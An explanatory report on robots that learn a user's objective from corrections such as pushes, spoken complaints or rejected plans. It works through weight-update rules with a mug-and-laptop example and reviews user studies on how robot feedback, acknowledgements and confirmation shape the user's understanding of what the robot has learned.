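# Feedback and confirmation when robots learn objectives from user corrections

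## What a correction is and what the user cannot see

Some robots learn what a user wants from corrections, such as when the user pushes the robot's arm, tells it something or rejects its plan. The robot uses each correction as evidence of what the user wants and adjusts its objective. The user can't see this adjustment because it happens in software. Robot feedback is anything the robot shows or tells the user about its learning, and is meant to make the adjustment visible. Confirmation is the user's answer about whether the robot's stated understanding is right.

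A robot arm is carrying a full mug across a desk, on a path that runs close to an open laptop. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop by hand. The arm gives way, clears the laptop, sets the mug down and returns to rest without any light or spoken message. The user cannot tell whether it will now keep away from laptops, keep away from everything, carry mugs higher, or take the old path again tomorrow.

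The last case is common. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes how standard controllers for physical contact treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields while the hand is on it and then returns to its planned path. The paper proposes treating the push as information about the goal instead. The arm can feel equally compliant to the person pushing it under either approach.

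### Objectives, features and weights

An objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores the robot's possible behaviours, where a higher score means closer to what the user wants. The behaviour in question is usually a trajectory, the path the robot follows, or plans to follow, through a task. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that the objective takes into account, such as height above the table. A weight is a number saying how much a feature counts, and in which direction. Losey and colleagues, like most of the field, write the objective as a weighted sum:

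score(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, each Φ is the value of one feature along it, and each θ is that feature's weight. (They also subtract a penalty for the effort the user spends pushing, so the ideal robot needs no correcting.)

The mug example uses two features, distance from the laptop and height above the table, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The user wants the mug well away from the laptop and fairly low, since a mug makes less mess when dropped from a lower height. Say the user's weights are 1.0 for distance and −0.5 for height. The arm starts with weights of 0 and −0.5, so it carries the mug low regardless of its distance from the laptop. The user's push moves the arm sideways but also upwards, because a jointed arm is hard to push in exactly one direction. An update rule that compares the pushed path with the planned one then shifts the arm's weights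 to 0.5 and −0.1.

| Path | Distance from laptop | Height above table | User's score | Arm's score before the push | Arm's score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wide and low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| Wide and high | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 0.31 |

Before the push, the arm chooses the straight path, which scores 0.15 under the user's true objective, while the best available path scores 0.50. The difference, 0.35, is called regret. After the push, the arm chooses the wide, high path, and regret falls to 0.15. But the push also taught the arm something false about height, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. If the mug was nearly past the laptop when the user pushed, the rest of the trip was too short to reveal this error.

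The example is invented, but *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023) uses a similar one, in which a robot arm moves a coffee cup and "avoid the laptop" is one of the features.

A weighted sum can express only what its features measure. If the user pushed because steam was drifting onto the screen, no choice of the two weights would represent that reason. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot should use known features where they fit, but should not have to treat a push that matches none of them as evidence about one of them.

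In this report, "correction" means any input from the user meant to change what the robot does or aims at. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, use the word more narrowly, for input that picks out an error and indicates a better action. They distinguish it from demonstration (performing the task for the robot), evaluation (grading what the robot did) and ranking (ordering several attempts). Turning down a plan would be an evaluation in their scheme. The robot has to treat a refusal differently from a push, but the broad sense is kept here because both leave the user wondering how the robot interpreted the input.

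### Three quantities and two gaps

The mug example involves three quantities. The user's true objective has weights 1.0 and −0.5. The learned objective, which is the robot's current estimate of the true one, has weights 0.5 and −0.1. The third quantity is the user's mental model, which is what the user believes the robot has learned and expects it to do. Users don't think in weights, but a user who has just watched the mug clear the laptop may well expect the arm to go round and stay low next time, which amounts to believing that the robot has learned the true weights of 1.0 and −0.5.

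A learning gap is the difference between the true objective and the one the robot has learned. There is also an understanding gap, which *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes as the gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned.

Closing either the understanding gap or the learning gap does not close the other. Suppose a screen shows the user that the arm now gives weight to distance and very little to height. This closes the understanding gap, and the user knows what to correct next, but the arm is still wrong about height. Suppose instead that the push closed the learning gap by teaching the arm the correct values, 1.0 and −0.5, but nothing showed the user that it had. A doubtful user may then push again, and because the second push is as imprecise as the first,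 it can make a correct estimate wrong.

The understanding gap is dangerous because the user cannot compare the true objective with the learned one, only with a mental model of it. In the mug example, the mental model matches the true objective perfectly, yet the arm is about to carry the next mug high.

Watching more trips helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the arm takes the wide, low path next time. With the distance weight at 1, any height weight between about −0.29 and −4 would make it choose that path from the three. The user learns that the arm chooses well on this desk, but little about what it would do on another.

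The two gaps affect each other. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) separates the three quantities mathematically and adds a fourth, the robot's model of the user's mental model. It defines "teacher-model drift" as any difference between what the robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Teachers in this work supply pairs of examples, one better than the other, instead of pushing the robot. In simulation, four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons. The robot needed about 1.1 rounds of teaching per dimension of the objective to reach a good match with the true objective, compared with 0.8 when every teacher's model of what it had learned stayed exact. In a study with 101 human participants, the robot began each of the user's rounds with a statement chosen to repair the user's mental model.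 The learned objective ended closer to the true one than without statements, but the effect was small (0.30 standard deviations of the within-person difference).

Some evidence also suggests that people can get better at teaching a robot without understanding it better. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle and state the purpose of each lesson in words. One group saw a match score, which showed how well the robot's learning matched those intentions. This group reached 81% of the maximum teaching score, compared with 73% for people told only whether the robot had learned something and 68% for people given no feedback. The difference between 81% and 73% only just reached significance on a one-sided test. But the group that saw the match score rated their own mental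 model of the robot at 2.06 out of 5, no higher than the other groups did. They were rating their understanding of how the robot learns, which is not quite the same as what it has learned, so the result is only loosely relevant to the understanding gap.

### The loop, step by step

Teaching by correction is a loop that starts when the user sees something wrong and corrects the robot by pushing, speaking or refusing. The robot then updates its learned objective, well or badly.

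The simplest feedback a robot can give is an acknowledgement, such as a beep, which shows that the correction arrived but not what the robot learned from it. Fuller feedback describes the learned objective or gives the user a rollout, which is a run of the robot's current behaviour, to judge. A robot with no display still provides some feedback. Habibian and colleagues point out that a user who pushes an arm can feel how hard it resists and see whether its path changes after they let go. If the robot saves up several corrections and learns from them all at once, the user cannot tell which of them changed its behaviour.

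These natural clues can mislead. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) argue in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that people assume a robot starts learning when its behaviour first visibly changes, so an arm may update many times before its teacher notices. People also sometimes think a robot is learning when it isn't. In three of the 20 studies they reviewed, participants adjusted their teaching to robots that gave scripted responses and learned nothing.

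The user then confirms or rejects the robot's stated understanding, and any further correction restarts the loop. Baraka and colleagues' definition of interactive robot learning requires both that the human influence the robot's behaviour and that the robot act or communicate in ways that influence the human's input.

At some point the user decides to stop teaching and let the robot work alone. An error here is more serious than an earlier one because there is no later step at which to catch it. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of training and asked how they would help. Sometimes they judged that the job was finished ("I think the robot has it all"), and sometimes they deliberately held back. The viewers saw only the robots' movements and could not step in, so the study shows how people reason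 about stopping but not how often they stop too soon.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described early versions of both worries in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The better known concerns the learning gap. Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He imagined a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Such a machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

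Wiener's other worry, which is less often quoted, was that people might have the power to change a machine's course but lack the information to decide when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but send back no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. A user who can push the arm but cannot tell what it has learned has much the same problem.

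Engineers responded to the first worry by having machines infer the purpose from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to an objective that would explain it; Losey and colleagues cite work going back to Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. In much of this work, the machine learned from complete demonstrations after they ended. Losey and colleagues instead inferred the objective from pushes during a task and changed how the robot finished that same task. Their model treats the true weights as known only to the human and each push as an observation of them. It has no variable for what the user believes about the robot's estimate. Habibian and colleagues, including Losey, later listed this work among methods that do not directly consider how the teacher might interpret the robot's behaviour.

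Interest in how robots can convey their objectives to people grew at the same time. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) is an early example. As Habibian and colleagues describe this line of work, an autonomous car picks driving situations that reveal whether it drives aggressively or defensively. This is harder for a robot that is still learning, because the objective it has to convey keeps changing. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, calls today's robots black boxes to the people teaching them, and treats telling those people what the robot has learned as part of learning.

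### What reporting the learning is meant to achieve

Habibian and colleagues claim three benefits for robots that report their learning. The first is better teaching, because a user who can see where the robot is unsure can focus effort there. The second is more trust, because the user can anticipate where the robot will succeed and where it might fail. The third is mutual adaptation, in which robot and user adjust to each other and may swap roles in a shared task. The journal version, *A survey of communicating robot learning during human-robot interaction*, keeps all three and says that closing the loop "can lead to" them.

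Their own experiment supports these claims unevenly. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair, correcting it by hand. In one condition they had only the arm's movements to go by. In the others, they also had either a computer screen or an augmented-reality headset with an inflatable wristband that squeezed the wrist, which indicated what the arm had learned and where it was unsure. With movement alone, people misidentified the arm's target chair leg 35% of the time and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They never made this mistake with either display, and the arm ended up more accurate. This is good evidence that the displays improve teaching, though the group was small. People reported more trust with the screen than with movement alone, but the headset's advantage was not statistically significant. The conditions did not differ on mutual adaptation, and the questions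 meant to measure it gave unreliable answers.

Habibian and colleagues see a general trend towards more trust, or something close to it, when robots report what they have learned. They "do not claim" that reporting always increases any one definition of trust, partly because researchers measure trust in such different ways. They also speak of aligning trust with what the robot can do, which differs from raising it. Calibrated trust is high where the robot will do what the user wants and low where it will not. In the mug example, the two aims conflict because an accurate report of 0.5 and −0.1 should lower the user's trust until another correction fixes the height.

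## Turning a correction into a new objective

A push touches the arm in one place and lasts a second or so, but the objective scores whole trajectories. Losey and colleagues get from one to the other by first estimating the path the user seems to have had in mind. The robot takes its planned path and bends it in the direction of the push, most sharply where the user pushed and more gently on either side, while the two ends stay where they were. It then measures every feature along both paths and changes each weight by the difference:

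new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α is the step size, which sets how much a single push changes the weights. A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the pushed path than on the planned one, and down if it is lower. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task. It can repeat the update at every time step at which it detects a force, so one long shove may change the weights several times.

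### The assumption about the user

The rule depends on an account of why people push the way they do. Losey and colleagues assume that the user steers the arm towards a path that scores well under the true objective, but stays fairly close to the planned path because pushing takes effort. People do this imperfectly, so the model makes better paths more likely without making them certain:

P(pushed path | θ) ∝ exp(score of pushed path − λ × squared distance from planned path)

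The constant λ sets how much the user minds the effort. The robot looks for the weights that best explain the pushes so far, while favouring weights near the ones it started with. It cannot sum over every path the user might have chosen, so the derivation uses a standard approximation for that sum, which yields the update rule above. In this derivation, the step size α is the variance of the robot's initial belief about the weights, so choosing a large α means assuming that the starting weights may be badly wrong.

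The derivation also assumes that the user prefers the pushed path to the planned one, and that the robot's features include everything the user cares about. It treats each push as separate evidence, although people sometimes make one push to set up or repair another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops this assumption and learns from several connected pushes together.

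The full model, before the simplifications, also assumes that the user has the most optimistic possible mental model of the robot and pushes as though it will learn the true weights and act on them perfectly from then on.

### Working through the mug example

The calculation is easier if the first feature measures closeness to the laptop instead of distance from it, so that a negative weight means "keep away". Suppose the user's true weights are −0.5 for closeness and −0.4 for height. The arm starts with weights of 0 and −0.4, so its height weight is already correct, but its objective doesn't account for the laptop.

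The planned path scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.2 for height. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop and lifts it a little in the process, which gives a path with 0.3 and 0.5. With a step size of 1, the new weights are:

closeness: 0 + (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.5

height: −0.4 + (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1

The arm has learned to penalize closeness to the laptop by exactly the right amount, but it has also lost most of its penalty on height, which the user never meant to change. This matters once the arm has a better option than the pushed path. Suppose another path goes around the laptop at the original height, with 0.4 for closeness and 0.2 for height. Under the user's objective, this path scores −0.28 and the pushed path scores −0.35, so the user prefers the lower path. Under the arm's learned objective, they score −0.22 and −0.20, so the arm chooses the higher, pushed path.

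Pushing again may not help. A second push with the same sideways and upward movement would raise the height weight to +0.2, and the objective would begin to reward carrying the mug high.

### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that the user means to change only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that changed most between the planned and pushed paths and updates only that feature's weight. In the mug example, closeness changed by 0.5 and height by 0.3, so the robot changes only the closeness weight. The weights become −0.5 and −0.4, exactly what the user wanted.

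The repair works here because the intended change happened to be the larger one. If the user stands at an awkward angle and pushes mostly upwards, giving a path with 0.5 for closeness and 0.6 for height, the robot wrongly picks height as the feature the user meant.

| Push | Change in closeness | Change in height | Weights after updating all features | Weights after updating one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
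| Mostly sideways | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5, −0.1 | −0.5, −0.4 |
| Mostly upwards | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

After the upward push, the one-feature rule leaves the arm with no preferences, because it erases the arm's preference about height and teaches it nothing about the laptop. Updating every feature would at least have taught the arm something about the laptop.

The rule also works poorly when the user wants to change two things with one quick push, because it ignores the smaller change. A longer push may avoid this problem, because the robot can pick a different feature at each time step. Picking the feature that "changed most" only makes sense if the features have comparable scales. If height ran from 0 to 100 and closeness from 0 to 1, the robot would nearly always infer that the user was correcting height. Losey and colleagues normalise their features for this reason.

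### What the experiments found

Their first user study compared learning from pushes with yielding to them and carrying on as before. Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. The researchers fixed the true objective and showed participants the path they should aim for. With the learning arm, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm stayed closer to the target behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the arm that only yielded.

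However, they did not find the learning arm more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode" and then behave correctly, which is a fair description of how a weight update looks from the outside. Each task had only one weight to learn, so the study could not reveal unintended learning.

Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup carried lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed exactly as intended, the two rules gave the same result.

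Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm, with mixed results. In one task, the arm started with the wrong objective for both the cup's angle and its height above the table. Updating one feature at a time brought the learned objective closer to the true one. In the other task, only the height was wrong. The one-feature rule protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but left the arm with a worse height than the all-features rule did (p < 0.001). The researchers don't explain this result, but it would be expected if some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it and the robot attributed them to the wrong feature.

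In both tasks the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. They knew which rule the arm was using, which may have biased their ratings. The force they used and the time they spent pushing did not differ significantly between the rules. The one-feature rule seems like a sensible default when several weights may be wrong, but the evidence comes from arms with two or three easily understood features.

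### When no known feature fits

Both rules assume that the robot's list of features includes the user's reason for the correction. Suppose the arm lets the mug tip, and the user twists it upright. The arm has no feature for tilt. If the twist also raises the mug by 0.3, the update moves the height weight from −0.4 to −0.1, just as before. The one-feature rule doesn't prevent this, because height is the known feature that changed most.

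Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, found a way to detect such cases from the user's effort. A person who wants the mug lower will push more or less straight down. A person who wants something else may also lower the mug, but by a roundabout push that would make little sense if height were the point. The robot therefore works out the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values and compares it with the push it felt:

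β = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the user can push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and β is the robot's confidence that its features can explain the correction. Suppose λ = 1 and the user's actual push has a squared size of 4. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 3.5, the user was efficient and β is 7. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of only 0.5, most of the user's effort went into something the robot does not measure, and β is 1.

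These values are hard to interpret by themselves, so the researchers calibrated them on pushes whose purpose they knew. The robot can then convert β into a probability that the correction is about a known feature, and shrink the update more when that probability is lower. In the tilting example, shrinking the update to a tenth of its size does little harm because the height weight only moves from −0.4 to −0.37.

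Twelve people tested the confidence estimate on tasks where the arm either had or lacked the feature they were trying to correct. When it lacked the feature, the arm with the confidence estimate ended up closer to the behaviour they wanted than one that always trusted its features (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no detectable difference, so the caution seems to do little harm. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the confidence estimate, but they did not feel that the arm understood the task any better. They were right, because shrinking an update keeps the arm from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

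The estimate has a serious weakness. It can fail to detect a missing feature that tends to vary with a known one, at least until the robot sees examples in which one changes without the other. Bobu and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the same idea to complete demonstrations. They asked people to move a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop.

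A robot can also have low confidence when its model already includes the relevant feature. When people demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula favoured moving it straight down to the table and keeping it there, so a single demonstration looked noisy. Low confidence may mean that a feature is missing, or only that people don't move the way the model predicts.

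### Learning the missing feature

A robot that detects a gap can ask the user to fill it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for "feature traces" when it has low confidence that it can explain a user's push. To teach distance from a laptop, the user places the arm over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. A few traces in different directions give the robot many pairs of positions where it knows which one has more of the feature, and it trains a small neural network on those pairs. It then adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and updates that weight using the push it could not explain.

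The learned objectives carried over to new situations better than ones learned from whole demonstrations of the task, and required less human input. The follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The user teaches the robot each feature separately, then how to combine them. Both versions require the user to know what the robot lacks and be able to show it by moving the arm.

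Verbal corrections can sometimes do this more directly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model checks whether the existing features cover a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It can also widen a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, or remove one it classifies as irrelevant. The correction determines only which features the robot uses, and their weights still come from demonstrations. In simulated navigation, a method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the correction required only a new feature, but 0.59 when it required widening an existing one. The full method did better across the tests, including when users made several corrections in a row.

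Users can also add features without waiting for the robot to detect a gap. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, built an interface for directing search-and-rescue drones in which operators sketch areas on a map and refer to them in structured phrases. In tests with ten public-safety experts, the interface matched their priorities as well as or better than inverse reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the data and computing time. This approach suits trained operators with a map in front of them, but someone steadying a mug with one hand is less likely to stop and define a feature.

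Even when a feature is on the list, the user can teach it poorly by giving examples that hardly vary it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot detects such features, names them in plain language and requests demonstrations that address them. In simulation and on a real robot arm, this method recovered the objective better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations.

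### Moving the objects instead of the arm

A push is ambiguous largely because moving an arm changes many things at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot instead replays the same motion while the user moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the arm's path never changes, only the moved object can explain the edit.

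For the mug, the user would slide a virtual laptop away from the path. Closeness might fall from 0.8 to 0.3, as it did with the push, but height would stay at 0.2. Put through the simple update rule, that edit gives −0.5 and −0.4, with no unintended change to repair. (Ngui and colleagues actually train neural networks to learn the feature itself, and leave recovering its weight from edits to future work.)

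In the most telling test, a harmless cup sat next to the laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. When the examples consisted of arm movements, all the models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When the examples consisted of moving the laptop, a model built around the arm's position relative to each object learned something close to the right feature. Two models that had to learn such relations avoided too wide an area, and the earlier feature-trace method could not link the feature to the laptop at all.

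The researchers made all the examples themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would make such clean edits, or would think to move the laptop when the robot's behavior is the problem. Edits also give little information about speed or posture, for which a push is the natural correction.

### Treating a correction as a comparison

Another recent approach, described in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), assumes only that the user prefers the corrected motion to the one it replaced, not that the corrected motion is ideal. It also draws comparisons from the moments before the correction, assuming that the user thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse until they stepped in. A neural network then learns a score that agrees with as many of these comparisons as possible.

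Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people supervising an arm that picked up and placed objects. One task was to infer where the user wanted the object to go. The error was the distance between the inferred probabilities and a target centred on the true goal, with 0 a perfect match. It was 0.073 using comparisons between the corrected motion and the motion it replaced, and 0.159 using comparisons from before the correction. The comparisons from before the correction were better for predicting when the user would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined both sources did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections it had not seen in training, but it was not significantly better than the best single source at either.

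The same tests cast some doubt on the weighted sum. When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of the same features, the error in inferring the goal rose from 0.073 to 1.574. Those features described motion towards a goal, such as its direction and smoothness, so the result may not carry over to laptops and mugs. But it suggests that a more flexible objective can fit people's corrections much better, although there would be no short list of weights to show them. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so it is not known whether the scores would reduce the need for further corrections.

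### What robot feedback has to expose

Suppose that after the first push the arm announces, "I will keep away from the laptop." This is true, and the user will probably agree, but it covers only the change from 0 to −0.5, which the user intended. The user needs to hear about the change in the weight on height, from −0.4 to −0.1, because they have no reason to suspect it. Robot feedback therefore has to include changes the user did not ask for, in terms they can act on, such as "I also care less about keeping the mug low."

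Feedback should also show what the robot ignored. An arm that updates one feature at a time discards the rest of the push, which may include something the user meant. An arm that discounts a push it cannot explain will feel much like one that never learns, unless it tells the user that it did not recognise the reason for the push. The arm used by Bobu and colleagues also did not register further pushes while it was still computing the update from the last one.

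When a user corrects a robot in language, the robot may unintentionally drop a feature from its objective. In the illustration from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the robot drops a feature concerning a bowl in response to a complaint about coffee and a laptop. The bowl may well be irrelevant, but the user said nothing about it and can object only if the robot mentions the change.

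## Acknowledging a correction without misleading the user

A robot arm can detect a push immediately, but it needs time to compute what the push should change. Until then, it can accurately signal only that it received the correction, and a chime is enough for this. Once it has updated its weights, it can signal that something changed. If it can also name the features involved, it can tell the user what changed.

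An acknowledgment can be true and still mislead the user. A robot arm that treats pushes as disturbances detects them but doesn't learn from them. An arm that updates one feature at a time changes only its weight on height after a mostly upward push. If the user hears "Got it!" in either case, they will probably stop correcting the arm.

### What "okay" means between people

People learn to interpret such signals in conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe grounding, the process in which speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. A listener may not notice that someone spoke, may notice but miss the words, may hear the words but miss the meaning, or may understand. The speaker can't see which has happened and so looks for evidence. Clark and Brennan argue that people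 want positive signs of understanding because they would often assume too much if they relied only on the absence of complaints.

Listeners can show that they understand through an acknowledgement ("uh huh" or a nod), a fitting next turn (such as an answer to the question), or continued attention (such as a steady gaze). Between people, "uh huh" is evidence of understanding because the listener could have asked for clarification and chose not to. A robot arm's chime is not evidence of this kind, because the arm would play it after any push it felt. But if the arm says "okay" instead, the user can reasonably take the word in its usual sense, as a sign that the arm understood the correction.

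Even a sincere "uh huh" shows only that the listener believes they have understood. In one exchange quoted by Clark and Brennan, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the other person says "Forty-one", and he corrects the last digit. A "yes" would have hidden the mistake. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number they were given more than 70% of the time, presumably to catch such mistakes.

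How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are trying to do, and two partners may set different standards. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep checking that the child understands long after the child is satisfied. A user who pushes a robot only to get one mug past one laptop needs less evidence that the robot understood than a user whose push will affect every later trip.

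Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applies the theory to machines. In her example, a man types a command to copy a report to "public", which he thinks is a directory, and then copies a budget there. After each command the computer shows only a prompt, which means it is ready for the next one. But he never created the directory, so the computer has written the report to a file called "public" and then overwritten it with the budget. Both commands were legal, so the computer had no error to report. Only the user could have spotted the problem, and to do so he needed the computer to show where it was putting his files.

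Unintended learning is also hard to catch, because the arm has made an ordinary update and detects no error. If it reports only failures, it won't report what it learned about height.

### Teachers who took "alright" for understanding

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. After each movement, the robot said something like "alright", "ok" or "hmm" and asked for the next one. When the teacher finished a sequence for one limb, the robot performed what it had learned so far and asked whether it was correct. The researchers programmed the robot to make one obvious mistake, either adding movements or leaving out most of those it had been taught.

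Eight of the 11 later said that, until the robot's first mistake, they thought it understood fairly well. Five said that its remarks after each movement had given them this impression. The remarks meant only that the robot had processed a movement, and they didn't identify which one. Its sensor sometimes confused extending a limb with shaking it, so the robot could say "alright" whether or not it had read the movement correctly.

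This evidence is suggestive but weak. Participants recalled their impressions after seeing the robot fail, and in their question the researchers invited them to imagine that it could "think" like a person. No group taught a silent robot, so the study cannot show how much the remarks added to a belief people might have formed anyway. Unplanned recognition errors occurred alongside the planned mistake, and the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical comparisons.

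Participants suggested that the robot name the limb it had recognised or show it on a screen. The robot already did something similar as a last resort, after three "negative" answers in a row. It told the teacher that it must have detected something different from what they had done, and it listed each movement it saw until the teacher approved the dance. Participants found this informative and less confusing.

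The robot arm with the mug could say from the start, "I felt a push away from the laptop and upwards." This is still an acknowledgement, because it doesn't mention the weights in the robot's objective, but it lets the user know that they lifted the arm by accident.

### A robot that only looked attentive

A robot's signals of attention can affect how people teach it, even without words. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, 2014) asked 59 adults to show a full-size humanoid robot everyday actions, such as cleaning a window or hanging up a phone, and analysed results from 58. The researchers told participants that the robot would try to copy them, but it did no learning. For one group, the robot's gaze followed the object or moved ahead to where the object was going. For another, its gaze moved at random between relevant places, with timing based on that of one-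 to two-year-old children. For a third, it stared at a fixed point.

People whose robot followed the action with its gaze took longer over their demonstrations than people whose robot stared (8.98 seconds against 6.74) and moved the object more slowly (0.24 metres per second against 0.32). When the robot's gaze was random, demonstrations took 8.89 seconds, and neither their length nor their speed differed significantly from those in the first group. This suggests that a robot may only need to look around the scene to make people teach more carefully, although the study doesn't prove that the two kinds of gaze have the same effect.

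After each demonstration, the robot copied either the whole movement or just the end position. People demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average when it copied the whole movement and 2.64 times when it copied only the end position. For actions such as cleaning a window, where the manner matters, the end-position average was 2.99. The extra demonstrations had no effect, because the robot always copied a given action in the same way.

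Vollmer and colleagues concluded that people generally treated a full copy of the movement as more correct, even for actions where only the end position mattered. An arm that replays the path the user pushed it along might therefore seem to have understood the correction, even if its weights haven't changed.

### When the robot updates and when it seems to

Dallas and colleagues offer a scale for describing such mismatches. It classifies robots by "coupling", meaning how closely their learning updates follow the teaching.

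| Coupling | When the robot updates | Example with the mug arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | The arm yields to each push and learns nothing |
| Singular | Once, usually after the session | The arm saves the day's pushes and learns from them overnight |
| Iterative | At intervals during the session | The arm learns after each mug it delivers |
| Step | Continuously | The arm learns throughout each trip |

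Some robots make some updates immediately and others later. For example, a robot arm might adjust its grip continuously but update its route preferences only overnight. A user who feels the grip adapt could easily assume that the route has changed too.

A researcher using the scale places the robot on it twice, first by when its model changes and then by when the teacher would first see a sign of change. The two placements can differ even when the robot is learning well. Suppose the mug arm updates one feature at a time with a step size of 0.2 instead of 1, and can choose only between its planned path and the pushed one. Each push then lowers its closeness weight by 0.1, but the arm doesn't switch paths until that weight falls below −0.24. The arm switches after the third push, which therefore seems to the teacher to have caused the whole change.

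Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers from the 195 references in the survey by Baraka and colleagues. They state that this was not a systematic review. None of the 20 robots had true step coupling. The robot used by Vollmer and colleagues appeared to come closest, but it had no coupling at all. Dallas and colleagues conclude that responsive behaviour can hide a complete lack of learning.

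That conclusion rests on three papers, including the 2014 gaze study, so the review adds less support than its date might suggest. The reviewers also inferred teachers' perceptions from each robot's behavior rather than asking the teachers. Designers can use the scale to identify where misunderstandings are likely, but they need a user study to find out whether those misunderstandings occur.

One of the reviewed studies found a benefit from a misleading signal. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues had a robot move to a new position between demonstrations, so it appeared to be learning as people taught it, although it learned only afterwards. People who saw it move cared more about giving varied examples, and the robot performed better. Dallas and colleagues nevertheless advise matching signals to real learning unless the designer means to distort the teacher's mental model. That exception is hard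 to justify for a home robot, because the user relies on that model to decide when to stop teaching, and the robot can ask for varied examples instead.

### Comparing the change with the intention

"I changed something" is good news only if the change is one the user wanted. The match score of Richter and colleagues tests for this. In their puzzle study, each lesson consisted of three tokens and a statement of its purpose in up to ten words. A language model translated the stated purpose into concepts, and the program compared these with what the robot had learned:

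mismatch = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

A score of 0 means everything the robot learned was intended, and 1 means none of it was. A lesson that taught nothing also scores 1. An on-screen "supervisor" gave participants the results so that they wouldn't think the robot itself could read their explanations.

If someone wants to teach the robot about large tokens but lays out three small ones, the robot learns "small". A participant told only whether the robot had learned something would hear that it had, while a participant shown the match score would see a complete mismatch. This may be why the group that saw the match score taught better.

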